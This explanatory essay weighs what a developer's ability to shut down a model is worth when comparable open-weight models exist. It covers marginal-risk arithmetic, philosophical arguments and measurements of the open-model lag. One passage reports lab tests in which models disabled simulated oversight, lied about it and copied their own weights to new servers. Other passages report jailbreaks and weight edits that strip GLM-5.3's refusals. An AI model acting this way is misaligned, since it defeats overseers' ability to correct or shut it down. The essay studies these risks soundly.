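# What one AI developer's ability to shut down its model is worth when comparable open models exist

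## What a developer can switch off, and why open models are said to make it matter less

Shutdown capability is an AI developer's practical ability to stop, throttle, restrict, roll back or patch a deployed model. This ability depends mostly on where the model runs. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or any of Anthropic's Claude models, runs on computers belonging to the developer or its cloud partners, and users reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it requests. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, has trained weights that anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

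*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) urges developers of the most capable models to keep control over access to them. It argues that testing before release will miss some risks, because some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems and faces real attackers, and because users keep finding tools and tricks that make a deployed model more capable than the one its developer tested. A sceptic can answer that controlling access adds little safety once somebody else has published a model about as capable, because people who lose access to the first model can switch to the second.

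### Weights, and what happens to a request

A language model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them, and each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the people who trained it.

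The file need not be very big. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company published that August. The larger has about 117 billion parameters (the weights plus some other learned numbers), which OpenAI compressed into 60.8 gibibytes so that the model fits on one graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on a machine with 16 GB, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100s, but copying it only requires a download. The leading closed models are also files, though they are probably much larger and need more than one chip.

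Inference means running a trained model. With a closed model, the user types a question, or a customer's program sends one through the API, and inference happens in a data centre. Software there checks which account sent the question and how many requests that account has made recently, and a filter may screen the text. The servers then run the question through the weights and produce an answer piece by piece. Another filter may screen the answer before it goes back to the user, who never receives the weights. Much of what makes the product safe is outside the weights file, which is why Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model (GPT-5) from the system around it (ChatGPT, with its interface, web access and content processing).

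### What the developer can do

Every request to a closed model passes through this infrastructure, so whoever runs it can interfere at each step. The mildest measure is to suspend an account. A developer can block one person or a whole group, or it can serve only an approved list of users, which lets it cut off the public while keeping emergency services connected.

A developer can also throttle its model by capping the prompts a user may send in an hour or the calls the model may make to other software. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit and later learns that an opposition force has been using agents (models set up to pursue a goal over many steps) to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, then spends several months finding the culprits before raising it again.

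Filters are the most familiar tool, and a developer can change them in a closed product within days, for every user at once. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it placed classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, in front of the model. According to the newsletter *Grounded*, these passed questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user so. Another safeguard silently gave weaker answers to people doing certain kinds of AI development. Users objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the substitution visible.

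A developer can roll back a faulty model by replacing it with an earlier version. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and a developer that is unsure which versions have it may have to withdraw several together. The developer can also patch the model by training it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this method steers the model away from dangerous output but does not remove the underlying ability.

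A developer can also stop inference outright. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Even a large service can be stopped within hours. A US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, and by 9:59 pm, *Grounded* reported, requests to the model returned an error. But stopping can break the products that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone could depend on them, and worry that companies will hesitate more to stop a model as dependence grows.

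Halting a training run is a different power because it acts on a model that may not have reached any user yet. The developer can stop the computers doing the training regardless of how it has deployed its earlier models.

### Four ways to deploy a model

The powers over a deployed model thin out as the weights move away from the developer.

| Power | Developer's own service | Partner's cloud | On-premises | Published weights |
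|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Yes | Through the partner | Only if the product needs a link to the vendor | No |
| Suspend an account | Yes | Through the partner | By ending the licence, if the vendor can enforce that | No |
| Throttle | Yes | Through the partner | Only by limits built in before delivery | No |
| Roll back | Yes | Through the partner | If the customer installs the older version | Users can ignore it |
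| Add a filter | Yes | Through the partner | If the customer installs it | Users can ignore or remove it |
| Halt a training run | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer's own runs only; others can go on training their copies |

A developer holds all six on its own service for as long as it keeps the weights secure. Anyone who stole the weights would in effect have an open-weight model and could remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

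When a model runs on a partner's cloud, control over it is divided between two companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock user guide, AWS copies a developer's software into accounts that AWS staff run, and the developer cannot access those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and answers. On that description, a developer whose model misbehaves on Bedrock cannot shut it down itself and has to get AWS to do so, under whatever contract the two have signed.

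AWS shares the job of watching for misuse. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it reserves the right to scan automatically for breaches of its own terms or the developer's. Some developers want more than that, and AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting, compulsory for certain models, under which AWS keeps customers' data and shares it with the developer. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Data retention* labels that setting as legacy and offers another, in which AWS staff review the material and the developer sees none of it, so the developer would learn of misuse second-hand.

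On-premises deployment means running a vendor's model on hardware that the customer owns or controls, sometimes cut off from the internet. The vendor's remaining control depends on what it built into the product before delivery. If the software must contact the vendor to renew its licence, the vendor can stop the model by refusing. If the machine has no outside connection, the vendor can supply a new filter or an older version, but the customer has to install it. The vendor can also order the customer to stop using the model, but it can't shut the model down remotely. Unlike a developer that publishes its model, the vendor still knows who has the copies and has a contract with them that a court can enforce.

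A developer loses even that once it publishes a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges that after its gpt-oss models are released, determined attackers could retrain them to bypass their refusals "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". It also warns businesses that they may have to build the protections that come with its closed products themselves. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a file, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who has saved a copy can still use it. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. If it also offers the open model as a service on its own computers, it can shut that service down, but this doesn't affect any other copy.

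Most developers that publish a model's weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, so "open-weight" is not quite the same as "open source". The difference hardly matters for recall, since users can run the model once they have the weights.

### Shutdown capability and corrigibility

Shutdown capability and corrigibility can each exist without the other. A developer has shutdown capability when it has the means to turn its model off. Corrigibility is the model's disposition not to resist when people try to correct it or shut it down.

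Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot shut down the copies on other people's computers, even if the model is perfectly compliant. Each copy would stop if the person running it wanted it to, but the developer has no access to it. That person can also retrain the copy until it is no longer compliant.

A developer may well be able to stop a model that resists shutdown if it runs on the developer's own servers, because the shutdown controls are not part of the model. Staff can cancel the model's access to other systems or cut the power to that part of the data centre, the bluntest option that O'Brien and colleagues list.

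The "may" is needed because a model that is skilled enough at resisting shutdown can reduce its developer's access to it. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own weights, and the model copied them to new servers. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete the key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. If a copy did get out, its developer would be in about the same position as OpenAI is with gpt-oss.

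### Kinds of harm, and two measures of risk

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, for instance to write malware. An accident is unintended harm from a system failing at its job, as when somebody relies on a model's confident wrong answer. Loss of control is harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" more narrowly, for scenarios in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

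Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Absolute risk is the total, regardless of what was there before. Marginal risk is the part that a particular model or decision adds to a stated baseline, so it depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. The same release can look alarming compared with a world without modern AI, in which a would-be attacker has a search engine and some textbooks, but trivial compared with a world that already contains last month's models.

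OpenAI asked both sorts of question before publishing gpt-oss-120b. Its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework, the published policy that ties safeguards to fixed levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology. It concluded that it would not, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version. This second conclusion is about marginal risk, measured against other developers' open models. Absolute risk can still rise, as Bengio and colleagues note, because a series of releases that each add an acceptable amount can raise the total substantially.

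### The argument

The case against relying on shutdown capability applies the marginal comparison to withdrawing a model instead of releasing one. Suppose a developer withdraws its closed model because people could use it to do harm. If someone has already published an open-weight model of similar capability, those people can switch to it, and nobody can withdraw that one. The withdrawal would therefore remove little risk, but honest customers would lose a service and competitors would gain some business. On this argument, the ability to shut down one model is worth little for safety as long as comparable open models exist.

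Substitution means switching from one model to another. The argument also depends on timing, because users can't switch to a comparable open model until one exists. Lead time is the number of months between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one.

Developers themselves reason this way. Anthropic understood the June order against Fable 5 to rest on a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company replied that the method had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other publicly available models could find them without a bypass. It did not specify whether those models were open-weight. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues, who want developers to be able to shut models down, wrote that a company that pulls its model as a precaution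 may fall behind commercially to less careful competitors. Some safety frameworks now address this with a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones.

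## The argument premise by premise, with the arithmetic

Written out step by step, the sceptic's argument looks like this:

1. A given harm requires a model with a certain capability.
2. An open-weight model already has that capability.
3. Whoever would cause the harm with the closed model can switch to the open one cheaply.
4. So withdrawing the closed model leaves the total risk nearly unchanged.
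5. Withdrawing a model costs something, and so does staying ready to withdraw it.
6. So the ability to withdraw the model is not worth much for safety.

Lines 4 and 6 are conclusions. The other lines are premises, and any of them can be false while the rest are true.

Premise 1 makes sense only for a particular harm and a particular kind of culprit. It also assumes that a capable model is what the culprit lacks. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may find laboratory skills and materials harder to get than information, in which case neither model matters much. Some harms depend on how a model behaves as well as on what it can do. A model must be good at hacking to break into outside systems against its developer's wishes, but an equally skilled model may never do so.

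Premise 2 has to hold for the task in question on the day the developer withdraws its model. An open model can match a closed one on a general benchmark and still fail at the one step an attacker needs help with. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues doubt that developers can judge this well. A rival may exaggerate its model's performance or use tests whose results can't be compared with others. Developers struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold for stricter protections. If a developer overestimates the open model, it will underestimate the value of being able to shut down its own.

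Premise 3, that switching is easy, depends on more than price. The GovAI brief is about marginal-risk clauses, but its conditions for misuse also apply to withdrawal. The misuser must know that the other model can help, be able to move to it with little friction, and gain nothing from using the closed model alongside the open one. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may well choose a famous model over a more dangerous one he has never heard of. Moving from a closed model to an open one can also be harder than moving between two closed ones, because he has to find the hardware and set the model up.

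Premise 5 is plainly true, but it covers both withdrawing the model and staying ready to withdraw it. Honest customers lose their service for as long as a withdrawal lasts. Staying ready costs money every day, because the developer has to keep the weights on machines it can reach, pay staff to watch for trouble, and perhaps turn away customers who insist on running their own copy. Some of that spending would happen anyway, since the same controls let the developer fix ordinary bugs.

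Even if all the premises are true, line 6 doesn't follow, because the argument never compares the reduction in risk with its cost. "Nearly unchanged" means that withdrawal removes a small share of the risk, but the comparison also depends on how large the risk was. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a withdrawal would prevent 100 units of harm and cost 40. If there is a one-in-ten chance of needing it this year, being ready to withdraw is worth up to 6 units a year (a tenth of the net gain of 60), and the sceptic has to show that readiness costs more than that.

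### Where the marginal comparison comes from

Line 4 is a claim about marginal risk. Researchers brought that idea into the debate on open models to help answer a different question, how dangerous it is to publish a model's weights. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, an early policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a six-step procedure. The analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society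 could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. That didn't make the six wrong, but none was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society. In its own analysis, the team judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. It found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could retrain open models to depict a specific person and get round any guardrails. These findings apply to the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models and defences improved.

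Some readers took "marginal" to mean "small". The researchers replied that they meant the risk, of whatever size, that open models add compared with closed models and other technology such as the internet. The case of the sexual images shows that a marginal risk can be large.

The 2024 procedure gives the sceptic less support than its vocabulary suggests. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative, so their framework covers misuse but not loss of control. They also cautioned that it was not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers. The sceptic does get some support from their warning against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself, since its safeguards can fail.

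The sceptic also uses an unusual baseline. Other industries do make marginal comparisons. For example, one principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

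### How much misuse a withdrawal prevents

Suppose that misusers would do a certain amount of harm with a closed model, and that its developer withdraws it. A share of them, *s*, switch to an open model. Those who switch do *q* times as much harm as they would have done before, where *q* is the open model's relative success. The rest give up. The harm that remains is *s* × *q* of the original, so the share that the withdrawal prevents is

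**1 − *s* × *q***

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. If 80% of misusers switch to the open model and it is half as useful to them, 40% of the harm remains and the withdrawal prevents 60%. If 95% switch and the open model is 95% as useful, about 90% of the harm remains and the withdrawal prevents about 10%.

| Share who switch (*s*) | Harm prevented if *q* = 0.5 | If *q* = 0.8 | If *q* = 0.95 |
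|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 24% | 9.75% |

The sceptic's argument works only if most misusers switch to the open model and that model is nearly as good. If nearly all of them switch but the open model is only half as good, the withdrawal still prevents about half the harm. It also prevents about half if the open model is nearly as good but only half the misusers switch.

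In the corner of the table that favours the sceptic, where *s* and *q* are both close to 1, small errors in either estimate greatly change the share prevented. That share is roughly the sum of the amounts by which *s* and *q* fall short of 1. If 5% fail to switch and the open model is 5% worse, the withdrawal prevents about 10%. If both figures are really 10%, it prevents 19%, so an error of five points in each estimate nearly doubles the answer. The GovAI brief points out that developers are not good at comparing their models with other people's. Lead time enters the formula through *q*, which stays close to zero until a comparable open model exists.

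Withdrawing the model can also turn out worse than the sceptic claims. Because users can strip out an open model's safeguards, *q* may be greater than 1. If 90% of misusers switch and then do 20% more harm than before, *s* × *q* is 1.08, and the withdrawal increases the harm by 8%. A developer in that position might do better to leave the model running with tighter filters and monitor the people it suspects. This assumes that it can recognise them, which Kapoor and colleagues doubted for vulnerability searches, because the same request can come from an attacker or from someone trying to protect a system.

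All these percentages are shares of the harm that people would have done with the closed model. If that harm was a tenth of all harm from AI-assisted misuse, preventing 60% of it would cut the total by 6%.

Accidents fit the same formula, with *s* as the share of users who move to another model and *q* as the new model's accident rate relative to the old one's. An honest user who has been getting bad medical advice isn't looking for another model that gives it, so there is little reason to expect *q* to be close to 1 unless the two models share the fault. Williams and colleagues expect accidents of this kind to grow with the number of people exposed, so moving users away from a faulty model should help even if other faulty models exist.

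### Failures that nobody carries to another model

Loss of control needs a different calculation from misuse. A misuser who loses one model still wants to do harm and looks for another, but when a developer stops a model that was about to act against the developer's intentions, there may be no one left who wants to cause the same harm with another model.

Suppose that *n* developers each run a model that has a probability *p* of causing a disaster. The failures are independent, and one disaster is as bad as several. One developer then makes its own model safe, for instance by shutting it down in time. This changes the outcome only if its model would have failed and none of the others would. So the developer's safety lowers the total probability of disaster by

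***p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹**

If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.56%. Making one developer safe lowers it to 8.65%, a reduction of 0.91 percentage points, close to the full 1 point it would be if that were the only developer. With three developers at 80% each, removing one developer's risk lowers the total from 99.2% to 96%, a reduction of only 3.2 points. These figures are also illustrations.

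| Developers | Risk from each | Total risk | Total once one is safe | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.56% | 8.65% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 20% | 48.8% | 36% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 80% | 99.2% | 96% | 3.2 |

Williams and colleagues similarly note that adding a second model with a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event could double the probability of such an event.

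In the first calculation, a rival's open model weakens the case for withdrawal simply by being available, because the misuser can switch to it. In the second, the open model matters only if it fails too. Even if it is as capable as the closed model, with a 1% risk of failure it will probably not cause the disaster that the closed model's developer has just prevented. The sceptic's argument succeeds in the second calculation only if disaster is nearly certain anyway.

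Even then, the argument may prove less than it seems to. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that it is a mistake to ignore small chances of very large harms. He wrote that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The 3.2 percentage points in the bleakest example amount to a chance 32,000 times as large.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes a closely related problem, in which two hypothetical airlines decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units to a bomb in its own passengers' bags. If its rival doesn't screen, there is also a 20% chance that the rival transfers a bag with a bomb to it. An airline can suffer the loss only once. Screening is therefore worth 100 to an airline whose rival also screens but only 80 to one whose rival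 doesn't, because a fifth of the time a transferred bag would have caused the loss anyway. If screening costs 95, each airline will pay for it only if the other does.

That sum counts only what an airline saves for itself. If one airline in the example screens and the other doesn't, the one that screens ends up 15 units worse off than if neither had, but the other ends up 180 better off, so together they gain 165. Similarly, a developer that considers only how a precaution affects its own business may reject one that would leave everybody safer on balance. The example doesn't show whether developers actually follow one another in such decisions.

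The calculation for AI developers depends on assumptions that could raise or lower the result. Developers use similar methods, so their models may share a fault. In the extreme case, where all ten models fail together or not at all, the total risk is just 1%, and making one of them safe does not reduce it. Customers who leave a withdrawn model may also run a rival's model more often or give it more to do, which could raise its chance of failing. If the shutdown would stop only half of the disasters, the developer should halve the figure.

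The assumption that one disaster is as bad as several favours the sceptic. It fits an unrecoverable catastrophe but not break-ins at companies, where a second incident does further damage. When harms add up like this, preventing one keeps its full value whatever other developers' models do.

### "If I do not, someone else will"

The argument also has a moral form: a developer might say that it does nothing wrong by continuing to offer a dangerous model, because people would get the same help elsewhere. Jonathan Glover (1975, Polish translation 2003) examines this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job if he refused. Glover observes that a hired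 killer could say the same. But he thinks the defence is very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences.

Glover distinguishes this argument from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. They have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all the bowls are empty again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, and he calls this the principle of divisibility. The principle applies to developers that each add a little to a growing risk, but it does not rebut the weapons scientist's argument, because his replacement would do all of the same work. In the misuse formula, *s* and *q* both equal 1 in his case.

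Glover considers the side effects of the scientist refusing the job. Refusing might free the scientist for useful research that his replacement would never have done. It might also make the work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A developer that withdraws a profitable model may likewise persuade others that the danger is real. But Glover thinks the balance may still favour taking the job if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work.

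Parfit answers more directly with a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet it is absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

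On this account, a developer that serves a dangerous model and another that has published one are like the two shooters if either model would be enough for an attacker. Neither developer could have prevented the attack alone, but together they could have. If the first developer would have withdrawn its model had the second not published, however, the second could have prevented the harm alone by not publishing, so by Parfit's definition only it belongs to the group. A developer that relaxes its safeguards only because a rival has released a comparable model therefore has a better defence than one that would have relaxed them anyway, though outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart.

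GovAI's brief draws a legal parallel with a worker who spent his career in five asbestos mines, none of which protected him. Exposure at any two of them was enough to cause his cancer, so each mine's operator can argue that he would have fallen ill even if that mine had protected him. Williams and colleagues write that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. They think AI developers could face similar claims, particularly a developer that recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor, though they do not attempt a full legal analysis. Such liability would add a cost to leaving a dangerous model running that is missing from premise 5. But one mine's precautions would still not have saved the worker, because four of the five would have had to protect him.

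The sceptic can reply that a developer is responsible for the outcome of its decision, not for keeping itself out of the harm. Glover has sympathy with this. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. If he refuses in order to preserve his own integrity, nineteen more people die. A developer that withdraws a model from hospitals and security teams while every attacker moves to an open one also harms other people to avoid being involved itself, though the harm is far smaller.

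An example from Parfit supports the same conclusion. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four people are ready to do it, so a fifth should save ten people somewhere else. Similarly, engineers who maintain a shutdown system that makes no difference might do more good elsewhere, for instance by helping to defend hospitals against hackers. But the fifth person knows that the other four will turn up. To be in the same position, a developer facing misuse would have to know that nearly all the attackers will switch to the open model and do nearly as well with it. If the danger is that its own model will act against its intentions, the developer would have to know that another developer's model will cause the same disaster anyway.

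## How close open models are, and what a lead of some months is worth

Most estimates for 2026 put the best open models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The sceptic's second premise, that an open model already has the dangerous capability, is therefore usually true of capabilities that closed models had half a year ago, but usually not of their newest ones.

### How researchers measure the gap

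Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open models lag, it took the highest-scoring open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months.

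"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Their uncertainty ranges overlap enough that the lenient test could count them as level.

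Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models off the market, and an index built from public results can miss those.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of tasks that models can handle. It draws on results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents and estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open-source software, fitted trends to these results and found that open models trail by about 4.4 months. In its fit, task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For open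 models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the gap would close in under a year, but Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

The lag also varies by skill. Mozilla reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 led closed models at building web interfaces, but Claude Fable 5 beat it by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, so graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a visual test in which models interpret photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

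When an open model matches a closed one, the lag in months is the difference in their ages, which doesn't show how far ahead the newest closed model is. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But Fable 5, which Anthropic had released and withdrawn that month, scored 60.

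Governments have looked most closely at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as website security and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The hardest tasks would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

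AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking in its own time. Two newer closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests than the short-task results. The simulated networks also have no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

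From these results, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warns against applying this estimate to anything except hacking. It also does not claim to know whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 lagged by the same four months in hacking but by longer overall, performing similarly to GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. A closed developer that looked only at general ability would have underestimated how useful this open model was to hackers.

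The newest figures, from late October 2026, are for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* cites a US government estimate that GLM-5.3 is around four months behind the leading American systems in hacking. It also reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The scenarios differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they make it unlikely that an attacker who lost access to Astra could carry on much as before with GLM-5.3.

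| Who measured | What they compared | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | Best available each day | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend across models | About 4.4 |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
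| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |

### What safety testers found in the GLM models

An open model with the right ability is only a substitute if it will do what the attacker asks. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. This suggests that an attacker who switches to GLM-5.2 will seldom have to get around a refusal. It doesn't show how much harm will follow, because a security team or a vaccine laboratory might legitimately ask for some of the same things.

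The evaluation of GLM-5.3 that drew the most attention came from a competitor, Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own and had offered only to selected defenders. On a benchmark of flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). That difference is too small to rank the two models.

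A harder Anthropic benchmark required models to take full control of a running program. GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other leading open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never did. K3 beat closed rivals at building web interfaces, so a high score in one kind of coding doesn't show that a model can do this.

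Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The Anthropic team then altered GLM-5.3's weights to suppress refusals. The unaltered model had refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but the altered version refused only 6% of them.

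Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and, as Tom's Hardware points out, is considering a stock-market flotation. The magazine also finds the altered model unsurprising, since people already share open models without refusals on Hugging Face, mainly for security testing. But CAISI and Irregular also support the claim about GLM-5.3's ability. Twelve days before Anthropic published, CAISI had called it the most capable open model for hacking, and Irregular reached the same view of the models it had tested. Z.ai's own figures are more modest about exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, so both sets of figures can be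 right.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. The closest thing to a rebuttal is its account of its precautions at the launch, when Baptista and Chen reported that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running an open model can trivially disable such external screening and monitoring, and can also train refusals away. Z.ai's account of the safeguards it built is therefore compatible with Anthropic's account of what an attacker can remove.

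### Why equal scores can mean unequal danger

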